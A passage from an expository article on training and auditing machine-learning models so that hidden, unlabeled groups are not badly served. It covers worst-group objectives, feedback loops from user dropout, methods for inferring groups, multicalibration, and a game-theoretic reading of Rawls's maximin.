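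Martinez and colleagues also bound how far a developer with labels could reduce the worst group's loss below what the label-free objective achieves. The reduction is at most the gap between the guaranteed level and the lowest possible average loss. If the guaranteed level is 0.5 and the lowest average is 0.2, labels could reduce the worst group's loss by at most 0.3.

### When the robust model is the ordinary one

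For classification, the looseness can give a developer the same model as average-loss training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for chi-square and related uncertainty sets in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* When the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer, the worst reweighting moves weight onto the people the model misclassifies. How far this raises the error rate depends only on how many such people there are, so the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error.

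The same is true of CVaR. Suppose model X makes all its errors in a hidden group that makes up 5% of the population, while model Y makes slightly more errors but spreads them evenly across the population.

| | Overall error | Hidden group's error | Average error of the worst-off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Model Y | 3% | 3% | 60% |

Model X scores better on CVaR, as it does on the average, even though it fails the hidden group far more often. The last column would be 100% for any model with an overall error of 5% or more, so all such models would have the same CVaR score.

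Developers usually train with a smoother loss that also depends on how confident the model is. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains with such a loss. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate ordinary classifier. With limited data or a less flexible model, a solution of robust training for a yes-or-no prediction also solves average-loss training with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily.

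Hu and colleagues attribute the result to two causes. Developers train the classifier with one loss but judge it by another, its error rate. The uncertainty set is also so flexible that any person's weight can change independently of anyone else's. When a model predicts a number instead, developers can use the same loss for training and testing, and a steeper loss can then make the model more robust.

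For wellbeing scored from 0 to 10, too, the overall average and the average among the worst-off can favor different policies, as with A and B. But if a government records only whether each household is poor, the poverty rate among the worst-off 5% is 20 times the overall rate, capped at 100%. Minimizing it therefore means minimizing the overall poverty rate, wherever the poor households are.

### Narrowing the set of reweightings

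Hashimoto and colleagues replied that their limit is still valid for classification and nearly tight in some examples. They accepted that the people their method singles out may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination, and they called the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

Hu and colleagues propose narrowing the uncertainty set so that only the proportions of categories the user defines, for example by when or where the data was collected, may change. In one experiment, they merged the classes of four standard datasets into broader ones and treated the original classes as subcategories. The table gives the percentage of errors under the worst shift in subcategory proportions within a set limit.

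| | Average-loss training | Unrestricted reweighting | Reweighting by subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Printed letters | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Unrestricted reweighting did no better than average-loss training on any of the four. Reweighting by subcategory did better on all of them, although it raised the ordinary error rate, from 17.5% to 34.2% on the letters. It also used the subcategory labels, so it is closer to group DRO than to a method for unlabeled groups. The choice of categories limits what it can do, because reweighting changes the size of each category but not its members.

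Duchi and colleagues narrow the set of possible groups without using group labels. They average the loss over people with the same recorded characteristics, then select the share of people for whom this average is highest. A person who does badly by chance no longer counts as badly served if similar people do well.

In the example with policies A and B, suppose the minority all live in one district, and the 475 people in pain are spread evenly over the others. The minority's district averages 4.0 under A and 6.0 under B, and every other district averages at least 7.0. The worst-off 5% are then exactly the minority, so the objective again reflects the full two-point difference. But if both groups are spread evenly over all districts, every district averages 7.04 under A and 6.95 under B. A then scores better on the objective, even though it harms the minority. The method can protect a group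 that nobody has labeled, but only if the recorded characteristics help to distinguish its members.

It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same expected loss, whichever group they belong to. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, when unrecorded differences in income or location also matter. They extend the method to allow for such differences, but the guarantee gets looser as the differences allowed for get larger.

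Estimation is also difficult because few people share exactly the same characteristics. Duchi and colleagues assume that similar people have similar expected losses. Even with this assumption, halving their proven upper limit on the estimation error would take about 2,000 times as much data when there are ten numerical characteristics. The method did much better in experiments than this limit suggests.

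Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the same idea to check a finished model instead of training one, which makes it practical for large neural networks. The user chooses attributes, such as age and race, and a second model predicts the first model's loss from them. The average prediction over the worst-off share of the data, after a statistical correction, estimates how badly a group at least that large could fare.

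They illustrate the choice of α with data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest of these groups. A user who can't settle on a share can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that meets that limit. If that α is 8%, then apart from errors in the estimate, the average loss is acceptable for every group that has at least an 8% share and can be defined by the chosen attributes.

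### The position in 2025 and 2026

Researchers accept the inequality behind the guarantee but dispute its practical value. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, concludes that methods such as reweighting "usually do not work as expected" when the population changes. An earlier paper states a similar finding in its title, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). Researchers still use these methods, and *PERO* includes both CVaR and group DRO among the standard approaches to robust training.

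*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) includes a method for choosing a policy that does well when the proportions of known groups change. The method assumes that the policy's effects within each group stay the same, and it needs a label for every group.

Even when groups are labelled, noise can make the wrong one look worst. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used group DRO to divide a language model's training between mathematics, coding and following instructions. The area that looked worst changed 52 times in 145 training steps. Outside steps with sudden spikes, the gap between the worst area and the next worst was smaller than the typical noise more than half the time. They got better results by limiting the influence of noisy measurements and by defining the worst area as the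 one that had slipped furthest from its own best level. This remedy requires tracking each area over time, which a developer can't do for a group that has no label.

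## What happens when badly served people drop out of the data?

The guarantees described so far cover one round of training on a fixed population. But people who get poor results from a service may stop using it, and the developer then retrains the model on data with fewer of them. The new model may serve the remaining members of their group even worse, so more of them leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this "disparity amplification". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "sampling feedback loop" and notes that a group may disappear from the data entirely.

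### A model of staying and leaving

In the model that Hashimoto and colleagues use, each group k has λ users in a given round. A fraction ν of them stay for the next round, and this fraction falls as the group's risk R rises. Then b newcomers join:

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}} = \lambda_k \, \nu(R_k(\theta)) + b_k$$

The developer retrains the model on everyone present, without knowing who belongs to which group, and the next round begins.

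A fixed point is a state in which newcomers exactly replace the people who leave each group, so retraining produces the same model. It is fair if all groups have the same risk. It is stable if group sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Stability matters because the number of users always fluctuates a little.

Average-loss training can have a fixed point that is fair but unstable. Suppose a model must use a single number to estimate the values of two groups, where everyone in one group has the value 1 and everyone in the other has −1, and the loss is the squared error. If the groups are the same size, an estimate of 0 minimizes the average loss and gives everyone a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues set the fraction of users who stay at e^(−loss), so about 37% of each group stay. With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, arrivals balance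 departures at about 1,582 users per group.

Now suppose that chance shifts the split to 51:49. The average-loss estimate moves to 0.02, slightly closer to the larger group.

| | Group at 1 | Group at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Loss | 0.960 | 1.040 |
| Fraction who stay | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| Share in the next round | 51.1% | 48.9% |

While the gap is small, it grows by about 10% per round, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds. The estimate eventually approaches 1. About 1,000 people from the smaller group still arrive each round, but 98% of them leave. Almost nobody leaves the larger group, so it keeps growing and the smaller group's share approaches zero.

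Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for equal-sized groups with equal risks. It compares two numbers. One measures how much a change in the groups' shares can raise a group's risk, and it is large when helping one group hurts another. Here, moving the estimate changes one group's loss at a rate of 2 and the other's at a rate of −2, while the average loss has a second derivative of 2. The measure is therefore (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The fixed point is unstable if this exceeds a limit that depends on retention. With K groups, the limit is

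$$\frac{1-\nu}{-\nu'/K} = \frac{1-e^{-1}}{e^{-1}/2} \approx 3.4$$

Here ν′ is the rate at which retention changes as risk rises. The limit is lower when people respond more sharply to a higher loss. It is higher when more people leave each round regardless of their loss, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, then make up more of the population. With absolute instead of squared error as the loss, no retention function makes the fair point stable, because the estimate jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

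### What the robust objective changes

A worst-group objective keeps the estimate at 0 whatever the groups' shares are, because moving toward either group raises the other's loss. Each group then keeps 37% of its users, and because equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the split moves from 51:49 back to about 50.4:49.6 in one round. In this example, minimizing the average loss over the worst-off share α of users gives the same estimate without group labels, provided α is no larger than the smaller group's share.

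Hashimoto and colleagues prove a more general result for their chi-square objective. Suppose every group makes up more than α of the current users and of the newcomers. Then every group's share stays above α as long as the worst-case risk is low enough in every round. How low it must be depends on who arrives and who stays. For example, suppose α is 5%, a group supplies 10% of newcomers, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. The worst-case risk must then be low enough that at least 80% of people with that risk would stay.

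Robust training makes the worst-case risk as low as the available models allow, but that may not be low enough. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to verify, because the developer doesn't know the groups' retention rates or their shares of newcomers.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with two groups and a classifier that draws a straight line between two classes. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. In each round, the fraction of users who left each group equaled that group's error rate. Average-loss training started with high accuracy for both groups, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training with α = 0.2 kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, far below the share that α was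 set to protect, the robust model was right about 75% of the time for that group.

### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five simple language models on average loss and five with the robust objective, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%.

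Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with suggestions from one of the models. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Each combination of model and dialect had 50 workers, for a total of 1,000 responses.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the long run rather than observing whether real users stayed with the software over several rounds. They estimated from the responses how satisfaction and retention depend on the mix of dialects, and put these estimates into their model. In the simulation, robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly lower figures for the majority. If a group gains b newcomers per round and keeps a constant fraction ν of its users, its size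 settles at b/(1 − ν). The rise in retention would therefore double the minority's eventual size, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the number of newcomers per round.

A yes-or-no question about future use is limited evidence for such a large effect. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers who retyped tweets in African-American English may not have spoken it.

Satisfaction did not simply follow the training loss. Hashimoto and colleagues were surprised by how satisfied the minority was under robust training. Based on written comments, they suggest that people valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the loss did not include. This mismatch happened to favor the minority, but in another application it could hide a failure.

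This kind of mismatch matters more in high-stakes decisions, and Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for them. They argue that fairness is a causal question, so a method that just reweights observed losses can control only limited aspects of it. A bank's model might predict defaults equally well for two groups but refuse far more people in one of them, and people may leave the bank because of those refusals even if the predictions are accurate.

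Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that dropout can also undermine other common fairness rules, such as requiring equal approval rates or equal false-positive rates across groups. A group can still shrink if people leave because of something the rule doesn't equalize, such as a high overall error rate. Under the conditions of their model, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling.

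### Do badly served people leave?

The evidence on whether poor service makes people leave is mixed. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service in *Stay or Stray*. Close to half of the listeners who mainly chose niche items went 30 days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular ones. People who left had also tended to click on items further down their recommendations, which suggests that the ranking suited them poorly. But listeners with niche tastes may differ in other ways that make them more likely to leave.

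Shashidhar and colleagues also derive a threshold for the popular group's share, above which the system drives niche users away. In one simulated setting the threshold was 35%, so the niche group dwindled even though it started as half of the population. When the groups' recorded features were different enough for one model to serve both, both groups stayed.

Other people stay despite worse treatment. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on an online platform and found that minority drivers were more likely than others to keep using it. New minority drivers were no more likely to quit than other new drivers.

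*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 people, in which participants applied for simulated loans and could pay to try to raise their credit scores. Participants who faced an AI model biased against their group judged it less fair, but were as willing to keep applying as those who faced an unbiased model. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where participants could not improve their scores, bias did affect their willingness to stay. So a developer can't conclude from steady user numbers that every group is well served.

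### Retraining in later work

*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) studies people who change their data in response to a model rather than leave. It proves that repeated robust training converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In artificial data where the minority was 20% of the population, robust training raised minority accuracy from 54% to about 66% but lowered overall accuracy from about 84% to between 68% and 73%. That is a large overall loss for a gain of 12 points in a group that small.

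Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that these conditions are strict and hard to check, and that Hashimoto and colleagues do not guarantee that repeated training converges. They give an example like the one above, with groups at 1 and −1, in which repeated chi-square training alternates forever between estimates of 0.2 and −0.2.

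The estimate swings because they find the worst mixture of groups for the previous model and then fit the new model to that mixture, which overshoots. If the developer instead chooses the model and the worst mixture together, as the robust objective requires, the estimate is 0 at once and stays there. The example is still a useful warning to developers who give extra weight to whoever did badly in the last round. Jin and colleagues propose a gentler penalty on squared losses, which needs no group labels, and prove that training with it converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

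People who leave one service may also find a better one. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) shows that when several services compete, each group tends to end up with a single service that specializes in it. This can give people lower losses than one service for everyone. But a household that a public program serves badly usually has no other program to join.

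Competition can also leave a service unable to learn about the people it has lost. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) simulated competing services that predict employment, using census data on 38,221 people in Alabama. One service was right for about 60% of the whole population, 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone. When it also trained on rival models' predictions for people drawn from the whole population, its accuracy rose to about 78%.

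### When people drop out of wellbeing statistics

A wellbeing average can rise because unhappy people stop answering the survey. In the earlier population, 95% of people score 7.0 and a 5% minority scores 5.0. Suppose the minority's score falls to 4.0 and half of its members stop responding.

| | Before | After: everyone | After: respondents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 6.90 | 6.85 | 6.92 |
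| Average of the worst-off 5% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.46 |

The worst-off-share average is even more misleading here than the plain average. The remaining minority respondents make up only about half of the worst-off 5%, and people who score 7.0 make up the rest. Setting α to 2.5% would have shown the fall to 4.0, but to choose that value, the planner would need some idea of how many people had stopped responding.

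Real surveys lose some groups of people more than others. *Comparison of the Rowe–Kahn Model of Successful Aging With Self-rated Health* followed 1,551 Scots born around 1932. By the fifth round of interviews, 36% had died and another 21% did not take part. Further exclusions for missing answers left 483 people in the analysis. In this group and a younger one, the people left out had been more negative about their health and satisfaction. *People in states worse than dead* reports a response rate of 66.5% in a Swedish survey of people aged 65 and over, with higher rates among people who were married, better educated, richer or born in Sweden.

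Dissatisfied people also die sooner on average. *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate* cites a Canadian study of 73,904 adults, in which the very dissatisfied had a 70% higher risk of death than the satisfied, with a margin of error from 16% to 151%. In a German study, the link disappeared once researchers accounted for self-rated health and physical activity, so dissatisfaction itself may not shorten lives. Even if it doesn't, average satisfaction among survivors rises because more of the dissatisfied have died.

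If someone who scores 5.0 for happiness dies in a population that averages 6.9, the average rises. The new average is accurate for the people still alive, but it is a poor target because it improves when unhappy people die. A total of everyone's scores over time would instead fall by 5 points for each year of life lost.

The analogy with retraining is incomplete. Not answering a survey doesn't by itself make anyone's life worse, and people skip surveys for many reasons besides bad treatment. A feedback loop forms only if a government uses the answers to choose policies, those policies neglect the people who didn't respond, and more people like them then stop responding.

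Statistical agencies can also adjust for missing answers by giving more weight to respondents from groups with low response rates, although this requires a record of who belongs to those groups. When a survey interviews the same people repeatedly, researchers can compare the earlier answers of those who stayed with the earlier answers of those who left. This works even for a group that nobody has labeled.

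## Can the hidden groups be found in the data?

To find a hidden group, a developer needs both data and an assumption about how the group shows up in the data. Suppose a survey records each person's district and life satisfaction but not their language, and in every district 10% of people score 3 and the rest score 7. These records fit a population in which the people who score 3 are exactly the speakers of a minority language. They also fit a population in which just as many people speak that language but are no more likely than anyone else to score 3.

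| Average life satisfaction | Minority-language speakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First population | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Second population | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Both populations produce the same records, so no analysis of the records can tell them apart. Translating public services might close a large gap in the first population, but the second has no gap.

### Clustering a model's internal features

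One common assumption, that a model represents members of a hidden group similarly, comes partly from failures in medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, was 0.87 overall. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in more danger. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test data had a drain, which kept the overall AUC high.

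A radiologist discovered this by looking through the model's errors. The researchers then tested whether an algorithm could find it too. They clustered the collapsed lung cases by the features that the model's final layer uses, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. The same technique failed on X-rays of bones and joints. Degenerative disease, which the model detected poorly, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

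Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a training method on this idea:

1. Train a model on average loss.
2. Within each class, such as landbirds or waterbirds, cluster the training examples by the model's internal features.
3. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
4. Keep the version that does best on its worst cluster in the validation data.

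Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3% on CelebA. The method brought no real improvement on images of skin lesions.

The clusters matched the true groups only loosely. On CelebA, the best cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but only about 14% of its members were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues took the features from a network already trained on a much larger image collection, that figure rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets the original features worked better, and the researchers had no automatic way to choose between the two.

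Clusters can reveal a problem even when training on them doesn't fix it. The skin-lesion model had an AUC of 0.957 overall but 0.875 on lesions that needed a biopsy to diagnose. In 70% of runs, the clustering separated out a set of harmless lesions, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy. But clusters can understate a problem. On Waterbirds, the ordinary model's accuracy was 76.8% on its worst cluster and 63.3% on its worst true group.

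Sohoni and colleagues argue that a group on which the model performs poorly must differ from the rest of its class in the model's features. If two groups in a class had the same distribution of features, the model would make the same mistakes on both. They are right, but the difference may be too slight for a clustering algorithm to detect.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

A developer can also use the model's errors directly, without clustering. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model briefly on average loss and lists the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a second model on data in which each listed example appears many times. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent. Only group DRO used group labels for training.

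| | Average-loss training | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The method assumes that the first model learns a shortcut that works for most examples, so its mistakes are concentrated in the group where the shortcut fails. This held on Waterbirds, where images of waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the listed mistakes. The list included 87.5% of those images. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% of the training data to 2.2% of the list, and the gain in accuracy was the smallest among the four datasets.

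CVaR training also gives extra weight to examples with high losses, but it reselects them at every step, which seems to explain part of its weaker performance. During CVaR training, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected images varied between 1% and 10%. Liu and colleagues also tried updating their own list during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% with updates every 10 passes.

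### Starting from a few labels

A developer who already knows which group to worry about may be able to label a small sample. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use such a sample to train a classifier that estimates how likely each remaining example is to belong to each group. Each example then counts toward a group's loss in proportion to that probability. With q for the probability that example i belongs to group g,

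$$R_g = \frac{\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i q_{ig}}$$

Suppose three people have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and losses of 1, 0.4 and 0. The group's loss is the weighted average, (0.9 + 0.2 + 0)/1.5, or about 0.73. Training then proceeds as in group DRO. On CelebA, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 labeled images, about 0.5% of the 182,637 labels that group DRO used to reach 88.7%. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* refines the method. The refined version used 3% to 15% of the group-labeled validation data and beat five other methods that need few or no group labels for training.

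Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, object to guessing who belongs to a sensitive group, because the guess may be wrong or may reveal something the person chose to conceal. Instead, they consider every way of assigning unlabeled people to groups that fits the known labels and the groups' approximate shares, and train the model against the worst one.

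Suppose a group makes up 50 of 1,000 people. Half the population has labels, including 25 of the group's members, whose average loss is 0.3. The worst assignment fills the other 25 places with the unlabeled people who have the highest losses. If their average loss is 0.9, the developer treats the group's loss as 0.6, and the true figure can't be higher. With no labels, the worst assignment would be the 50 people with the highest losses, so the method would be the same as minimizing CVaR.

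Lokhande and colleagues assume that labels are missing at random when they estimate a group's share from the labeled people. If the group's members are more likely than others to withhold their label, the estimate will be too low, and the group's true loss could exceed the supposed worst case. Their method allows a margin for such errors, but a wider margin makes the training more conservative.

### Covering every group that the records can describe

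The developer may not need to identify the hidden group if a guarantee covers every group it could be. The developer defines a large family of overlapping groups, such as all those defined by a few yes-or-no questions about age, sex and clinic, and seeks a guarantee that holds for each one.

Multicalibration does this for predicted probabilities. Among people to whom a calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. In a multicalibrated model, this also holds within every group in the family. Write y for the outcome (1 or 0), f for the prediction, S for a group and I for a range of predictions. In a common version, every S and I must satisfy

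$$\Big| E\big[(y - f(x))\; \mathbf{1}\{x \in S,\ f(x) \in I\}\big] \Big| \le \epsilon$$

The average is over the whole population, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. With ε = 0.01, predictions for a group that makes up 5% of the population could be too high by an average of 20 percentage points.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that correcting the predictions for each group separately doesn't work when groups overlap. A correction for women may worsen the predictions for people over 75. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes corrections in rounds. Each round trains a set of decision trees on the current predictions and the features the developer has chosen as important, such as age and country, then uses the trees to correct those predictions. The rounds stop when another would no longer reduce the loss on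 validation data. The developer doesn't have to list any groups, which is useful because, according to Tax and colleagues, engineers often struggle to define them.

Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. MCGrad beat a standard recalibration method in 24 of 27 live tests, and in a separate comparison it reduced prediction loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These results show that the method is practical at scale. But the loss is an average over all users, so it doesn't measure how much the worst-served groups gained.

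Calibration alone doesn't make predictions accurate. If 10% of a group will fall ill, predicting a 10% risk for every member is calibrated for that group but doesn't help a doctor find the patients who need treatment. Multi-group learning instead limits each group's regret. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove that a single predictor f can satisfy, with high probability,

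$$R_g(f) \le \min_{h \in H} R_g(h) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(|H|\,|G|)}{n_g}} \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Here H is a set of comparison models, G is the family of groups, n is the number of training examples from the group, and C is a constant. The first term on the right is the lowest loss that any comparison model achieves on the group. Adding groups weakens the guarantee only slightly. With 1,000 comparison models, going from 1,000 groups to a million makes the last term about 22% larger. Small groups get a weaker guarantee, because the last term doubles when a group has a quarter as many examples.

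Tosh and Hsu also describe related work on subgroup fairness by Kearns and colleagues, who try to meet fairness conditions for a very large family of overlapping groups at once.

Recent theory shows that such broad protection can be slow to achieve and hard to check. When predictions arrive one at a time, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total multicalibration error after T predictions can grow roughly as T^(2/3), faster than for ordinary calibration. At that rate, halving the average error takes about eight times as many predictions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* finds that measuring an existing model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model.

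A less demanding option is to audit a finished model on the worst group that the chosen attributes can define. Li and colleagues audited four models that predict warfarin doses, using records of 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even on the worst-off 5%. But for all four, the loss on the worst-off 5% was up to six times the average.

Li and colleagues also audited models that classify land use from satellite images, and checked the audit against later data. On images from before 2014, one model had the lowest average loss, but another did better on the worst groups that could be defined by location, date and similar records. On images from 2016 to 2018, the second model was 56% accurate and the first 51%. In Africa, where accuracy was lowest, the second model was 38% accurate and the first 31%.

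All these guarantees and audits require recorded features that can identify the hidden group, at least roughly. An audit by district would miss the gap in the language example.

### Group labels in the final choice of model

The main objection to methods that claim to need no group labels is that many of them use those labels to choose the final model. Liu and colleagues tuned their method's settings, such as how long to train the first model, by worst-group accuracy on group-labeled validation data. When they tuned by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary average-loss training tuned with group labels reached 72.6% and 47.2%, so it did better than their two-stage method tuned without them.

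Tuning doesn't take many labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled validation images were enough to reach 86.9% worst-group accuracy, although half as many gave only 76.0%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know which groups to label. Later methods often have the same requirement. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) needs group labels for the best tuning, and *ProME* (2026) uses them to fit the final layer and select the model.

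Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, explain why the data can't always replace these labels. Suppose a model must classify images of digits using shape and color. In the combined data, shape points to the right answer for 75% of images and color for 85%, and whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. At least two pairs of hidden groups, each splitting the data in half, could lie behind these figures:

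| | Shape is right: group 1 | Shape is right: group 2 | Color is right: group 1 | Color is right: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Second possibility | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In the first case shape is the reliable cue, because it works equally well in both groups. In the second case it is color. The combined data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which cue to trust. Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists much more generally.

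Lin and colleagues also tested an existing method that infers groups from an ordinary model's mistakes. On new images where the unreliable cue was usually wrong, its accuracy was 67.2% when shape was the reliable cue and 17.8% when color was the reliable cue. A method given the true group labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. Inferring groups from mistakes works only if ordinary training prefers the unreliable cue, and *Just Train Twice* also depends on this condition. Lin and colleagues suggest using additional records, such as the time or place of each observation, and give conditions under which these are enough to identify the reliable cue.

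### Choosing a model without group labels

Some researchers have answered the objection by selecting models without group labels. Sohoni and colleagues selected models by their performance on the worst cluster, and *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) does the same. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) infers groups in the validation data and reports nearly optimal worst-group accuracy. On five datasets, *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) rivals methods that use group labels for validation, but it warns that such benchmarks differ from real situations with unknown biases. In a preliminary test on bird photographs, *Just Mix Once* (2022) selected models by average accuracy and lost only about 5% compared with *Just Train Twice* tuned on group labels.

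These results may depend on having enough examples from the hidden group in the validation data, even if they are unlabeled. Kirichenko and colleagues make this point about one earlier method, and experiments by Sohoni and colleagues suggest the same. When they weighted the Waterbirds validation data to match the training data, in which few birds have the "wrong" background, choosing by the worst cluster gave 76.2%. Without that weighting, these birds counted for more and the figure was 83.3%, close to the 83.8% from choosing with the true labels.

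*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) states a similar condition. Its method can do well without group labels if the validation data resemble the population the model will serve. The method reaches 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference examples chosen using group labels.

Delzer and Bender tested a harder case, in which the smallest group had ten of 1,000 images and only two of those were in the validation data. With two images, one mistake lowers the group's accuracy from 100% to 50%. To find the groups, they used a technique that clusters images by which parts of each image influenced the model. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they had to pick out clusters by eye. Even then, they couldn't recover the gender groups in CelebA. In a set of cancer images, the technique picked out a black bar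 that covered part of some pictures instead of the difference in coloring between hospitals that the researchers were looking for.

The method that performed best most consistently in their study needs no group labels. It alters an image until the model's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine comparisons, although a second model, trained on balanced data, stood in for the expert. A real expert wouldn't need to know which groups exist, but would need to recognize the right answer for cases that are rare in the data.

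## Does protecting the worst group mean the same for wellbeing as for prediction error?

A worst-group objective has the same mathematical form for prediction error and for wellbeing. But a developer can often find a model that works well for every group, while a planner may have no policy that can raise a particular group's wellbeing. People also disagree about how much priority the worst-off should get, and better data would not settle that disagreement.

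### Rawls's argument as a game

The philosopher John Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people who follow the maximin rule there should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their place.

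Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, frames this as a game in which one player designs a society and an adversary then decides which group the designer will belong to. The adversary always picks the worst-off group, so the designer does best by making that group as well off as possible.

Weaker adversaries lead to other familiar objectives. Let the adversary choose the probability w that the designer ends up in each group, and let the designer care about expected wellbeing. With m for a group's average score, the designer looks for

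$$\max_{\text{policies}} \; \min_{w} \; \left[ w_1 m_1 + \dots + w_K m_K \right]$$

| What the adversary may choose | What the designer should maximize |
|---|---|
| Any probabilities | The worst-off group's score |
| Only the groups' real shares | The population average |
| Any probabilities that give each group at least a fraction γ of its real share | A mix of the average and the worst-off group's score |
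| Which group gets which probability from a fixed list | A Gini welfare function, with the largest weight on the worst-off group, the next largest on the second worst-off, and so on |

The third result takes only a few steps to derive. Write p for a group's real share. The adversary has to give each group a probability of at least γp. These minimum amounts add up to γ, so the adversary can distribute the remaining 1 − γ freely:

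$$w_k = \gamma p_k + (1-\gamma)\, v_k$$

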